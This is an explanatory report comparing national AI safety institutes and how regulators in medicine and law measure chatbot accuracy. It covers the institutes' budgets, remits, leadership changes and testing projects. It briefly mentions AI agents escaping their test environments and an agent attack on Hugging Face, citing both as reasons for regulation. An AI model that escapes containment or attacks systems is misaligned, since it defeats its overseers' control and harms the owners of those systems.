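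CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, may matter more. Under it, CAISI helps test AI models at the procurement stage for USAi, a GSA platform that gives federal agencies access to AI tools. This work meets the French test from the international network, which is that somebody is waiting for the answer and can act on it. The government can decline to buy a product without passing a law. If procurement tests came to include accuracy, companies selling to the government would have a commercial reason to meet a standard that remained voluntary for everyone else. The tests would mostly measure performance on government office work, though, and a model that summarises documents well for a civil servant may still advise patients badly.

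### A small budget and no permanent head

In November 2026 the Associated Press described a centre in some trouble. Its story, which appeared as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. That is also the amount Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024, so the centre has had no increase to match its growing list of models to test. The ratio implies that UK AISI gets roughly $80 million a year. (The £100 million that Araujo and colleagues gave for the British institute was start-up funding, not a yearly budget.)

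The $10 million is a ceiling, since Congress appropriated "up to" that amount for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The $55 million figure that also circulates appears to be for AI work across all of NIST.

Congress may provide more. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, which would have taken the centre past its British counterpart. He also proposed removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. He withdrew both amendments, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers, and the committee's chairman promised to keep working on the funding. After the committee vote,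 the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. (Other bills in Congress would create a new regulator for frontier AI.)

The bill would give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and make it harder to abolish or redirect. At present a commerce secretary can rename the centre and rewrite its duties without a vote, as Lutnick did in 2025. This puts both kinds of testing at risk, because the next secretary could drop a medical test that a hospital group had spent two years helping CAISSI to develop, or biological evaluations that a team was still building.

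CAISSI's $10 million budget limits what it can do more than the wording of its duties does. The voluntary-standards clause mostly allows it to work on standards, without ensuring that it will. Even Obernolte's original $20 million might all go to frontier testing, since he argued that the centre would have too many responsibilities for the money.

Leadership has been just as unsettled. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage CAISSI. A White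 House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press, citing two former officials, described the reporting arrangement as informal.

Both accounts rely mainly on unnamed sources, but they agree on the direction of the move. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the centre would gain prominence and perhaps money. Neither man's office regulates medicine, law or finance, and the arrangement will probably pull the centre further towards cybersecurity and frontier models, the main concerns of the people now in charge.

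CAISSI is still publishing, despite the report that it "has stopped publishing its research". Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre no longer released its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. It published the GLM-5.3 assessment in September and the incident practices in October. On 24 November, about two weeks after the Associated Press story, it released the draft guidance on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But its two newest documents are guidance for other people's tests, and its newest assessment of a particular model covers a Chinese one. The complaint may still be fair if it means that the public no longer learns how new American models perform.

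A reliability test is of little use to a hospital that can't read the results, whereas a weapons test can be useful even if only the developer and a few officials see them, and some details should stay secret anyway. The Associated Press compares CAISI with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. A centre that had to clear its results with the White House would struggle to do the same for medical chatbots.

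### How Britain narrowed its institute's remit

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to explore risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on the most serious risks.

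Ministers presented this as a clarification. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work wouldn't change, and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That may well describe how staff spent most of their time, but it is harder to reconcile with the launch, when the government had put bias and misinformation within the institute's scope. An official who wanted the institute to test a recruitment tool for discrimination could have cited the 2023 aims, but not the 2025 ones.

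Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee that his department was dealing with bias and free speech through other programmes. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which covers ways of checking that AI products are fit for use. Neither is a direct replacement. A programme that supports outside projects doesn't give the government its own team of testers with early access to new models. Kyle didn't explain which of the two would handle free speech, and he didn't mention misinformation.

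Kyle also said nothing about accuracy in medicine or law. Ministers explicitly ruled out only bias and freedom of speech in 2025, though the institute's critics and defenders often treat the decision as excluding all everyday harms. Accuracy is outside the institute's focus because it isn't on the list of serious risks with security implications. Of the programmes Kyle named, AI assurance is the most likely to be responsible for accuracy, if any is, because its purpose is to help the whole economy adopt AI safely.

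The list of what UK AISI should study includes chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud and child sexual abuse. The 2025 announcement created a criminal misuse team to work on such crimes with the Home Office, and one of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make abuse images. These harms are grave, but they happen every day and to one victim at a time. The British government has in effect defined the institute's remit by security and crime rather than by the scale of the harm. The remit covers a model that helps a fraudster write convincing messages to pensioners, but not one that gives the same pensioners bad advice about their savings, even if they lose just as much money.

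UK AISI has taken on fraud and still tests frontier models for hacking and weapons. This weakens one argument against sector work, that an institute can't take on common harms without losing its focus on extreme ones. But UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's funding, and a criminal misuse team can use much the same methods as a weapons team, since both study what a determined person could get a model to do. Measuring how often a chatbot misleads an honest user would be a bigger change from its current work.

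Some of the hard cases don't fit clearly within the British remit. A payment agent that fails at many banks at once involves no criminal, but Kyle warns in his letter that risks may come "from the models themselves" as the country deploys AI in critical infrastructure, so the institute could probably justify studying such shared failures. A chatbot that encourages self-harm is harder to include because nobody is attacking anything and the harm has no obvious connection with national security.

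UK AISI still studies some effects of AI on ordinary people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the institute and the University of Oxford, found that the AI systems they tested were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This research fits Kyle's promise to protect Britain from people who would use AI against its institutions and democratic values.

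However, the study measures how far AI can influence people when persuasion is the aim, and a model can be persuasive whether or not what it says is true. This is closer to catastrophic-risk testing than to measuring errors in normal use. The study does show that the institute can run experiments on how people respond to AI. If it can measure whether a conversation changes someone's donation, it could presumably also measure whether one changes their decision to call an ambulance. The main obstacle is that UK AISI has not been instructed to do so.

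### The letter of November 2026

The British institute's latest advice to ministers focuses on frontier risks. Its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day, and the MP Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors reported that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety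 methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise could come from victims getting better at recognising AI's involvement, but the increase supports the institute's emphasis on hacking.

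He then proposed four principles, which he wants to take into Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies. And governments should try to get the most benefit from AI while reducing the dangers.

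The third principle could affect UK AISI's workload more than any change of name has. Burnham didn't say who the independent experts would be, but they could come from the institute, which already tests frontier models and works with the companies. If even a few of its evaluators had to work inside each leading developer, it would have fewer people for its other work, including its current research on fraud and persuasion.

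## What India and other countries ask of their institutes

India's government wants its institute to do much of the work that Britain and the US have left out. Under a November 2025 policy, the IndiaAI Safety Institute should draft standards and tests with sector regulators, who would keep the power to enforce them. Almost a year later, a senior official still described the institute's formal creation as yet to come. Japan's institute has working groups on healthcare and robotics, while the EU's AI Office has legal powers over the most capable models and leaves most sector work to national authorities.

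### India's plan

*India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) recommends that India govern the uses of AI through existing regulators and not regulate the underlying technology. For example, the central bank would oversee AI in banking, and the securities regulator would oversee it in the stock market. The guidelines come from a committee that India's IT ministry appointed in July 2025, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. The ministry released the guidelines, but they are not legally binding.

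The committee lists ten functions for the institute. The most relevant is to work with agencies and sector regulators to develop draft guidelines, codes and standards, along with "respective evaluation metrics and testing frameworks". This is standard-setting in the weak sense that the institute would propose standards without imposing them. For a chatbot that advises patients on doses, the institute might draft the mix of questions and the marking scheme, and a health authority would decide whether to require the test.

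Ravindran and colleagues expect some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matures, with sector regulators enforcing them. An error limit for medical chatbots could therefore start as the institute's draft and end up binding every vendor, without the institute gaining legal powers. The change to binding rules could take a long time, because the committee tells regulators to avoid heavy requirements such as licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary.

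The plan is vaguer about who would work with the institute on medicine and law. Its list of sector bodies includes separate regulators for banking, securities and insurance. For health it names the Indian Council of Medical Research and the National Health Authority, but not the drug regulator, which belongs to the health ministry. It names no body for the legal profession. The committee calls the list illustrative, so others could join, but for now the institute's partners would be mostly in finance.

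The plan also doesn't specifically mention accuracy. The committee wants India to publish common standards in the medium term for content authentication, data integrity, fairness and cybersecurity. It wants the institute to promote tools for reducing bias, testing fairness and explaining a model's decisions. A chatbot that gave equally bad advice to everyone could pass a fairness test. The institute would have clear permission to measure error rates, which UK AISI lacks, but no instruction to start with them.

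The committee also wants India to assess AI risks using "empirical evidence of harm", and proposes a national database of AI incidents to supply it. This approach favours everyday errors, because the database would record patients who took the wrong dose but not a biological attack that hasn't happened. The committee partly allows for this by suggesting that the database also include classified intelligence about cyberattacks and disinformation.

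Ravindran and colleagues still include severe dangers in their plan. They list loss of control and national security among six categories of risk, and they want the institute to test AI systems for risks in general. Their examples of security threats are disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, but not biological weapons, which are a major concern for the British and American institutes. For loss of control, they mostly recommend safeguards for a system's operator, such as human review of critical decisions, audit trails, and automatic cut-offs for trading algorithms that move too fast for a person to supervise. A bank could adopt all of these without any government body testing a frontier model.

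### Why India chose a broad remit

When India's government announced the institute in January 2025, it said that its research would use Indian datasets and suit the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025). Language is the strongest reason for this local focus, because an American test of medical advice in English doesn't show how the same chatbot performs when a farmer describes his symptoms aloud in Tamil.

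Suppose one language accounts for 2% of a chatbot's questions, and the chatbot gets 30% of them wrong, compared with 4.5% in every other language. Its overall error rate would be about 5%, which wouldn't reveal the problem. Testers would have to measure each language separately to find it. If each language needs about 1,825 test cases, as the legal research tool with a 5% error rate did, English and ten Indian languages need about 20,000 in total. At ten minutes per answer, experts would spend more than 3,300 hours marking them, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person.

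This resembles the British argument for testing weapons, that a government should concentrate on work nobody else will do. American and British institutes have little reason to build a medical test in Tamil. Companies have some reason, because India is a large market, but they also choose which languages to support and which results to publish.

India's position in the industry is another reason for the broad remit. Analysts told CNA (*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, 2026) that India isn't yet pushing the AI frontier, so the wider use of AI and its consequences are a more immediate concern. The government is paying for domestic models, and in November 2026 the start-up Chariot released a family of them that handles speech and text in English and ten Indian languages. These are useful, but they don't make India a rival to the American or Chinese laboratories.

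In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, calls India "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models". He wants rules to stay voluntary for the models themselves but become binding where companies use them, in areas such as credit, insurance and hiring. He would change his mind about the models if an Indian laboratory began training at frontier scale. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured, a company that tests AI, also wants tests that account for Indian languages, accents, caste and religion, but he would go further and let an independent regulator delay the release of an unsafe frontier model.

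Padmanabhuni's company would probably gain from more testing, but he has a point. A country that uses foreign models is exposed to their dangers even if it has no say in their design. An AI-assisted attack on an Indian bank, for example, would do the same damage wherever the model's developer was based. Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's AI programme, made a similar argument in October 2026. He cited Anthropic's restricted model Mythos and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as evidence of a "dire need" for regulation and safeguards.

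India's main disadvantage in testing frontier models is its lack of access to them. It would have to negotiate its own agreements with the leading companies or rely on the American and British institutes' results. But it could test models with public weights without anyone's permission, as CAISI does with Chinese models, so it could do some frontier testing now if it had the staff.

In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, predicted that Indian companies would support an institute because national testing capacity could help fend off burdensome regulation and make Indian products easier to sell abroad. Companies that support testing for these reasons may be less enthusiastic about a test that many of their products fail.

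### Thirteen projects

The institute has a hub-and-spoke design. A small central secretariat would handle research, drafting and training, while universities, companies and other partners take on individual projects. India's AI researchers are spread across many universities, and the design lets the government use their skills without hiring them.

The government has chosen these projects in two rounds under the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission. A list from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, describes the first eight:

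- IIT Jodhpur is developing "machine unlearning", a way to remove specific knowledge from a trained model without damaging the rest.
- IIT Roorkee is generating artificial data to reduce bias in datasets.
- The National Institute of Technology Raipur is working on bias in medical images and diagnostic decisions.
- A defence institute in Pune and a private company are building AI that can explain its analysis of crowds for security purposes.
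- A group that includes IIT Delhi is developing ways to train models across many computers while protecting privacy.
- IIIT Delhi, a separate institution, is designing a three-step certificate of fairness.
- Civic Data Labs is writing open-source tools that let citizens help to audit algorithms.
- Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a university, is looking for gaps in how existing frameworks test language models in particular uses.

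In October 2025 the government picked five more from over 400 proposals. According to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025), three of them detect deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people). A fourth measures gender bias in language models that advise farmers, and the fifth is Anvil, a tool for probing the security of generative AI.

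Very little of this work is on reliability in particular sectors. The projects on bias in diagnosis and farming advice study whether a system treats groups differently, not how often it is wrong. The project at Amrita might lead to measurements of error rates because it studies how people use language models. None of the 13 descriptions mentions errors in legal research or financial advice.

The projects involve almost no catastrophic-risk testing either. Neither Anvil nor the machine unlearning project tests whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon, though Anvil could help find security holes in an AI product and machine unlearning might one day remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. The Indian projects suggest that work on bias and deepfakes can crowd out work on both accuracy and catastrophic risks.

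The fairness certificate may be the most useful precedent. Its three steps are to assess the risk of bias, choose the measures, and run the tests. The project's partner is the Telecommunication Engineering Center, a government standards body that also works on two of the other projects. A certificate for accuracy could follow the same steps, with a standards body involved from the start.

### Does the institute exist yet?

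Official descriptions differ on whether the institute has been set up. Ravindran and colleagues called it "recently established" in November 2025. Three months later, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) listed it among the new institutions that the guidelines recommend creating. Business Standard reported in September 2026 that the government had set it up. On 7 October, Shrivastava said the number of projects would grow after the institute's "formal constitution" (Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026)).

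The most likely explanation is that the institute is still a programme inside the IndiaAI Mission and does not yet have its own legal status. A programme can pay universities to do research, but it is less suited to signing a testing agreement with a foreign company or keeping a medical test up to date for ten years. Shrivastava also said that 13 projects were in place, the same number the government had reached a year earlier.

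The criticism grew that autumn. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world. At the event where Shrivastava spoke, Mayank Vatsa, an AI researcher at IIT Jodhpur, said that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions used to compare models. Vatsa spoke as an insider, since his university leads one of the government's projects and co-leads another.

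It is fair to ask about benchmarks because they are easier to produce than the rest of the plan. Indian doctors could write and check a set of dosing questions in Hindi or Tamil without access to unreleased models or new legal powers. The farming project aims to produce a public benchmark for gender bias, so Vatsa's complaint may soon be out of date for bias, but it would still hold for medical and legal accuracy.

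Money and staff are harder to assess. Ravindran and colleagues recommend "adequate resources" for the institute but don't say how much. India isn't short of public money for AI, since the IndiaAI Mission has arranged access to more than 38,000 of the specialised chips that run AI models. But the institute most needs people who can write test questions.

### From voluntary guidelines towards a law

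The government has answered its critics by promising new rules. In November 2025 the committee thought India didn't need a separate AI law. By April 2026 a new group of ministries, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026). The IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said in July that India might need dedicated legislation (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). He later called for "a well-calibrated set of rules" that wouldn't stifle innovation (IANS, 2026, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*).

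Ravindran seems to have become more worried. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026), he and Joshi respond to the AI agents that escaped their test environments by arguing that India needs independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules for access to them. This puts more weight on outside testing than the voluntary approach his committee favoured a year earlier.

On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) quotes him as saying that industry would have to undertake "a bulk of these regulations". On 25 November, more than two weeks after the deadline, Krishnan said the papers were in their "final stages", according to webindia123's *AI regulation papers in final stages, to be released shortly* (2026). Hindustan Times'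 *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that on 6 December there was still no paper and that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models.

That reason suggests that frontier models now influence a policy that began with everyday uses. The final rules could still give the institute work on specific sectors, but officials who rewrite a paper because of new frontier models may well want more frontier testing too.

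Vaishnaw also announced that the government will draw up a list of approved companies, and only those on it will be able to bid for AI projects in central and state government. He presented the list as a way to ensure that departments use AI safely. It could matter sooner than a law. If companies had to pass an accuracy test to join the list, the institute's work would have an immediate use, much as CAISI's tests do in American procurement.

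### Japan, Singapore and South Korea

Japan comes closest to doing what India has planned. Its institute has working groups on healthcare, robotics, data quality and how to check that a product meets a standard. In 2024 it published a guide that lists ten things to consider when evaluating an AI system, including misinformation, fairness and robustness. A hospital could use such a guide, although the guide lists topics rather than setting an agreed error rate.

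Japan's government created its AI safety institute by administrative decision and gave it no enforcement powers. Japan's May 2025 AI law also relies on voluntary compliance, as Ravindran and colleagues note in a survey of other countries' approaches. Japan takes part in the international network's joint tests of advanced models but has done less frontier testing of its own than Britain or the US.

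Singapore divides the work among several bodies. Its institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which started in 2022 with S$50 million and became the safety institute in 2024. Two other programmes, both voluntary, deal more with particular uses. Veritas, which the financial regulator leads, helps banks and insurers check whether their AI is fair, and AI Verify is a general testing toolkit. A Singaporean bank can therefore get a test designed for finance without the institute having to build one.

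Singapore also helped lead the network's first joint test, with the American and British institutes, in late 2024. The three institutes tested a Meta model on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. None of these tests covered a catastrophic risk. Even the institutes that now concentrate on security began their cooperation with a reliability test, probably because it was much easier to share than a weapons test.

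South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, authorises the science minister to run a safety institute, which had already opened in November 2024 inside a state research institute for electronics. The Act places duties on companies whose AI has a "high impact", including in healthcare and lending, and adds safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing. Fines are low, at up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The Act doesn't require the institute to set error limits for medical or financial AI, and the ministries for those fields keep their own powers.

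### Canada, Australia and France

Canada set up its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It mainly supports research on the risks of advanced AI, through a national research council and an independent research organisation. The government had planned to regulate high-impact uses separately, under a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act that would have dealt with many everyday harms. The bill died in January 2025, although Ravindran and colleagues' guidelines, published ten months later, describe it as still before parliament.

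Australia joined the international network before it had an institute. It announced one in November 2025, with A$29.9 million, to test emerging AI capabilities and help existing regulators deal with the risks. A month later the government dropped its plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI and chose to rely on existing laws. The institute's advice to regulators therefore matters more, since a medicines or financial regulator will have to apply those laws to new products, often without evaluators of its own.

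France set up its institute, INESIA, in January 2025 without creating a new organisation. INESIA coordinates four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, a computer science research institute, a team of government data experts, and the national testing laboratory. The laboratory already tests industrial and medical products, so INESIA brings together experts in frontier AI and in product testing, who can cooperate without having to learn each other's jobs. But INESIA has no regulatory powers and depends on its members to lend it staff.

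### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has more legal power than any of the national institutes. Under the AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must document them, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

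The Act also regulates many professional uses, including medical devices and credit scoring, but it leaves most of that work to national authorities and independent bodies that certify products. Separate standards organisations write the technical details. The EU regulates both frontier risks and sector reliability, but uses different evaluators for each. Few countries have the money and people to do this. The AI Office alone has more than 125 staff, about ten times as many as the American institute had in 2024.

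### What explains the differences

| Country | Legal basis | Work on particular sectors | Frontier testing | Home and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Government policy | Yes, draft standards with regulators | Possible under the remit, little so far | IndiaAI Mission, 13 outside projects |
| Japan | Government decision | Yes, healthcare and robotics | Mainly joint tests | Existing IT agency |
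| Singapore | Government designation | Mostly by other bodies | Mainly joint tests | University centre, S$50 million from 2022 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In the Act, but ministries keep their powers | Yes, alongside research | State research institute |
| Canada | Government decision | Not a main task | Mostly research | C$50 million over five years |
| Australia | Government decision | Supports regulators | Part of the remit | A$29.9 million |
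| France | Government decision | Through the testing laboratory | Through member bodies | Four existing bodies |
| EU | AI Act | Mostly by national authorities | Yes, with legal powers | More than 125 staff |
| US | Government decision, bill in Congress | Allowed but not required | Yes | $10 million a year |
| UK | Government decision | No, apart from crimes such as fraud | Yes | About $80 million a year |

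The presence of frontier developers explains some of this. The US has most of the leading Western companies, and Britain is home to Google DeepMind. Their institutes have narrow remits and do a lot of frontier testing, while those in India and Japan, which are further from the frontier, have taken on more sector work. But Canada and the EU also have few frontier developers, yet Canada's institute concentrates on advanced AI and the EU has the strongest powers over frontier models. To test those models, an institute needs access to them, either through an agreement, as Britain has, or through control of a large market, as the EU has.

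Having sector regulators explains even less of the difference between institutes' remits, because all ten jurisdictions have them. Britain and India are the most useful comparison, because Ravindran and colleagues recommend an approach for India very similar to the one they describe in Britain, where existing sector regulators apply a set of principles to AI. Yet Britain keeps its institute away from medical and legal accuracy, while India wants its institute to help the regulators measure it. The case for a narrow remit rests on the fact that these fields already have regulators. India's plan starts from the same fact but assumes the regulators will need technical help, so it gives the institute the job of providing it.

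The remaining explanation, political choice, probably explains the most. Britain dropped bias from its institute's work in February 2025, and the US rewrote its institute's duties four months later. Neither country had gained or lost a major developer or a sector regulator in the meantime. Ten cases are too few to be conclusive, especially since the governments copy one another, but these two changes are hard to explain otherwise.

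Broad remits may also look more popular than they are, because a government can write one easily. India has asked its institute to draft standards, test systems, forecast effects on jobs, train officials and represent the country abroad, but it has not yet shown that the institute can do any of these well. Japan's working groups are better evidence that an institute can take on sector work, since they already exist, and they would be stronger evidence if they produced a test that hospitals used.

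## Who already sets accuracy standards in medicine, law and finance

Medicine, law and finance had regulators long before chatbots existed. None of those regulators sets a single maximum error rate for the AI tools in its field, but that alone doesn't leave a gap for an AI safety institute to fill. A regulator might lack a good way to measure errors, legal power over the product, money, or staff who understand AI. An institute can help with measurement and provide some expertise. It can't give a regulator new powers, and an institute with CAISSI's budget has no money to share.

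### Medicine: the maker's claims decide

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treat software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which help doctors read scans. The maker must show that the device works for its stated purpose, and the accuracy required depends on that purpose. Makers can agree with the FDA in advance how they will update and retest a model, so they don't need a new approval for every planned change.

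A company that sold the dosing chatbot as a way to choose a dose would probably have to go through this process. If it sold the same model as a general assistant and made no medical claims, it generally wouldn't, even if many people asked it about their medicines. American law also exempts some software that advises doctors, as long as the doctor can check the reasons for the advice.

Many people use general chatbots for the decisions that device rules are meant to cover. *CARE-Bench* cites a poll in which 41% of Americans who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. It also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, which found that nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or condition.

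The boundary is hard to draw for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI built for health questions but says isn't for diagnosis or treatment. In the test where it recommended too little urgency in about half of emergencies, it also recommended too much in 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home. The answer format may have affected both figures. A standard for such a product would need a limit on each kind of error, and somebody with medical authority would have to decide how many unnecessary hospital visits are acceptable to catch one more emergency.

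A maker's own tests could also make a chatbot look much better than it is in patients' hands. In the randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, the models were far better at naming relevant conditions on their own than when members of the public used them. Users left out important facts and struggled to tell the models' good suggestions from the bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could tell them.

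The models did less well at deciding what a patient should do. Given the full scenario, they chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. Clearer conversations would therefore have solved only part of the problem with these models, which are now about two years old.

Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test medical chatbots with varied, real users before release. The FDA or MHRA could ask for such a trial from a company that wants to sell a device, but neither has an obvious way to require one for a general assistant.

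There is little evidence on tools that clinics have tried with their own patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four studies, published between 2018 and 2024. All four tested systems that follow fixed rules or decision trees, not machine learning. In the Dutch study, researchers recruited 4,456 people but could check the app's advice against a nurse's for only 126 of them.

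There is more research on the text of chatbots' answers. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* finds that models are generally accurate on common medical questions but less accurate on rare or complex diseases. Their answers often require a university reading level. *CARE-Bench* cites an older survey in which 36% of American adults had basic or below-basic health literacy, so a correct answer may still leave a patient unsure what to do.

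For products that count as medical devices, regulators lack an agreed way to test something whose results depend so heavily on the conversation. An institute could help design one. Regulators already have the legal power and access to doctors, and the applicant pays for the trial. They also lack legal authority over general chatbots. A better test might persuade a legislature to extend the rules, but until then companies could ignore the results.

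### Law: courts punish people and leave the software alone

Courts and professional bodies regulate lawyers, but vendors don't need a licence to sell lawyers a research tool. An American lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it, and judges can punish one who cites a case that doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a Manhattan judge penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. England's High Court warned in 2025 that lawyers who cite invented cases could face contempt proceedings. Some courts have written the duty to check into their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes one state's requirement for filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

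The official limit on invented cases is therefore zero, stricter than anything an institute is likely to propose. But lawyers also need to know how far they can trust a tool, and in early 2024 they had little information except advertising. LexisNexis, for example, promised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that kind of promise. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan in advance, and checked the answers by hand. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate, compared with 42% for Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters' other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

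Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. An answer that linked to a real case could therefore still count as a hallucination. In a trial run, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. The products have changed a lot since the study, so its percentages are out of date, but a citation to a real case can still mislead a lawyer.

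#### Fewer invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At the same pace, the fourth-quarter total would be about 200.

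Charlotin credits most of the decline to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases "all things considered". The decline is more impressive because lawyers seem to be using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

The database can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without causing problems. Charlotin mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that AI had produced false material, so he misses mistakes that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. The latest figures may also rise as more cases are reported. His coverage is strongest in the US, where court records are easier to get. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected or confirmed cases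 by late October (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Subtler errors may be replacing some of the invented cases. In February the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, said the problem is now often false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A lawyer can check in seconds whether a case exists. Hicks describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records. But somebody still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

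#### What newer tests find

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can produce complete and correct legal research. Fifteen practising American lawyers wrote and reviewed 413 questions, each with a list of everything a correct answer must contain. The agent can search the web and a database of court opinions for up to three hours. It passes a question only if its answer includes every required point and its citations are valid.

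The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions. With partial credit it scored 85.4%, so a typical answer covered most of the required points but left something out. Only 4.3% of all the models' answers failed purely because of a bad source, so a lawyer who checked every citation would have missed most of the failures. All the models did worse on questions that required reconciling conflicting authorities.

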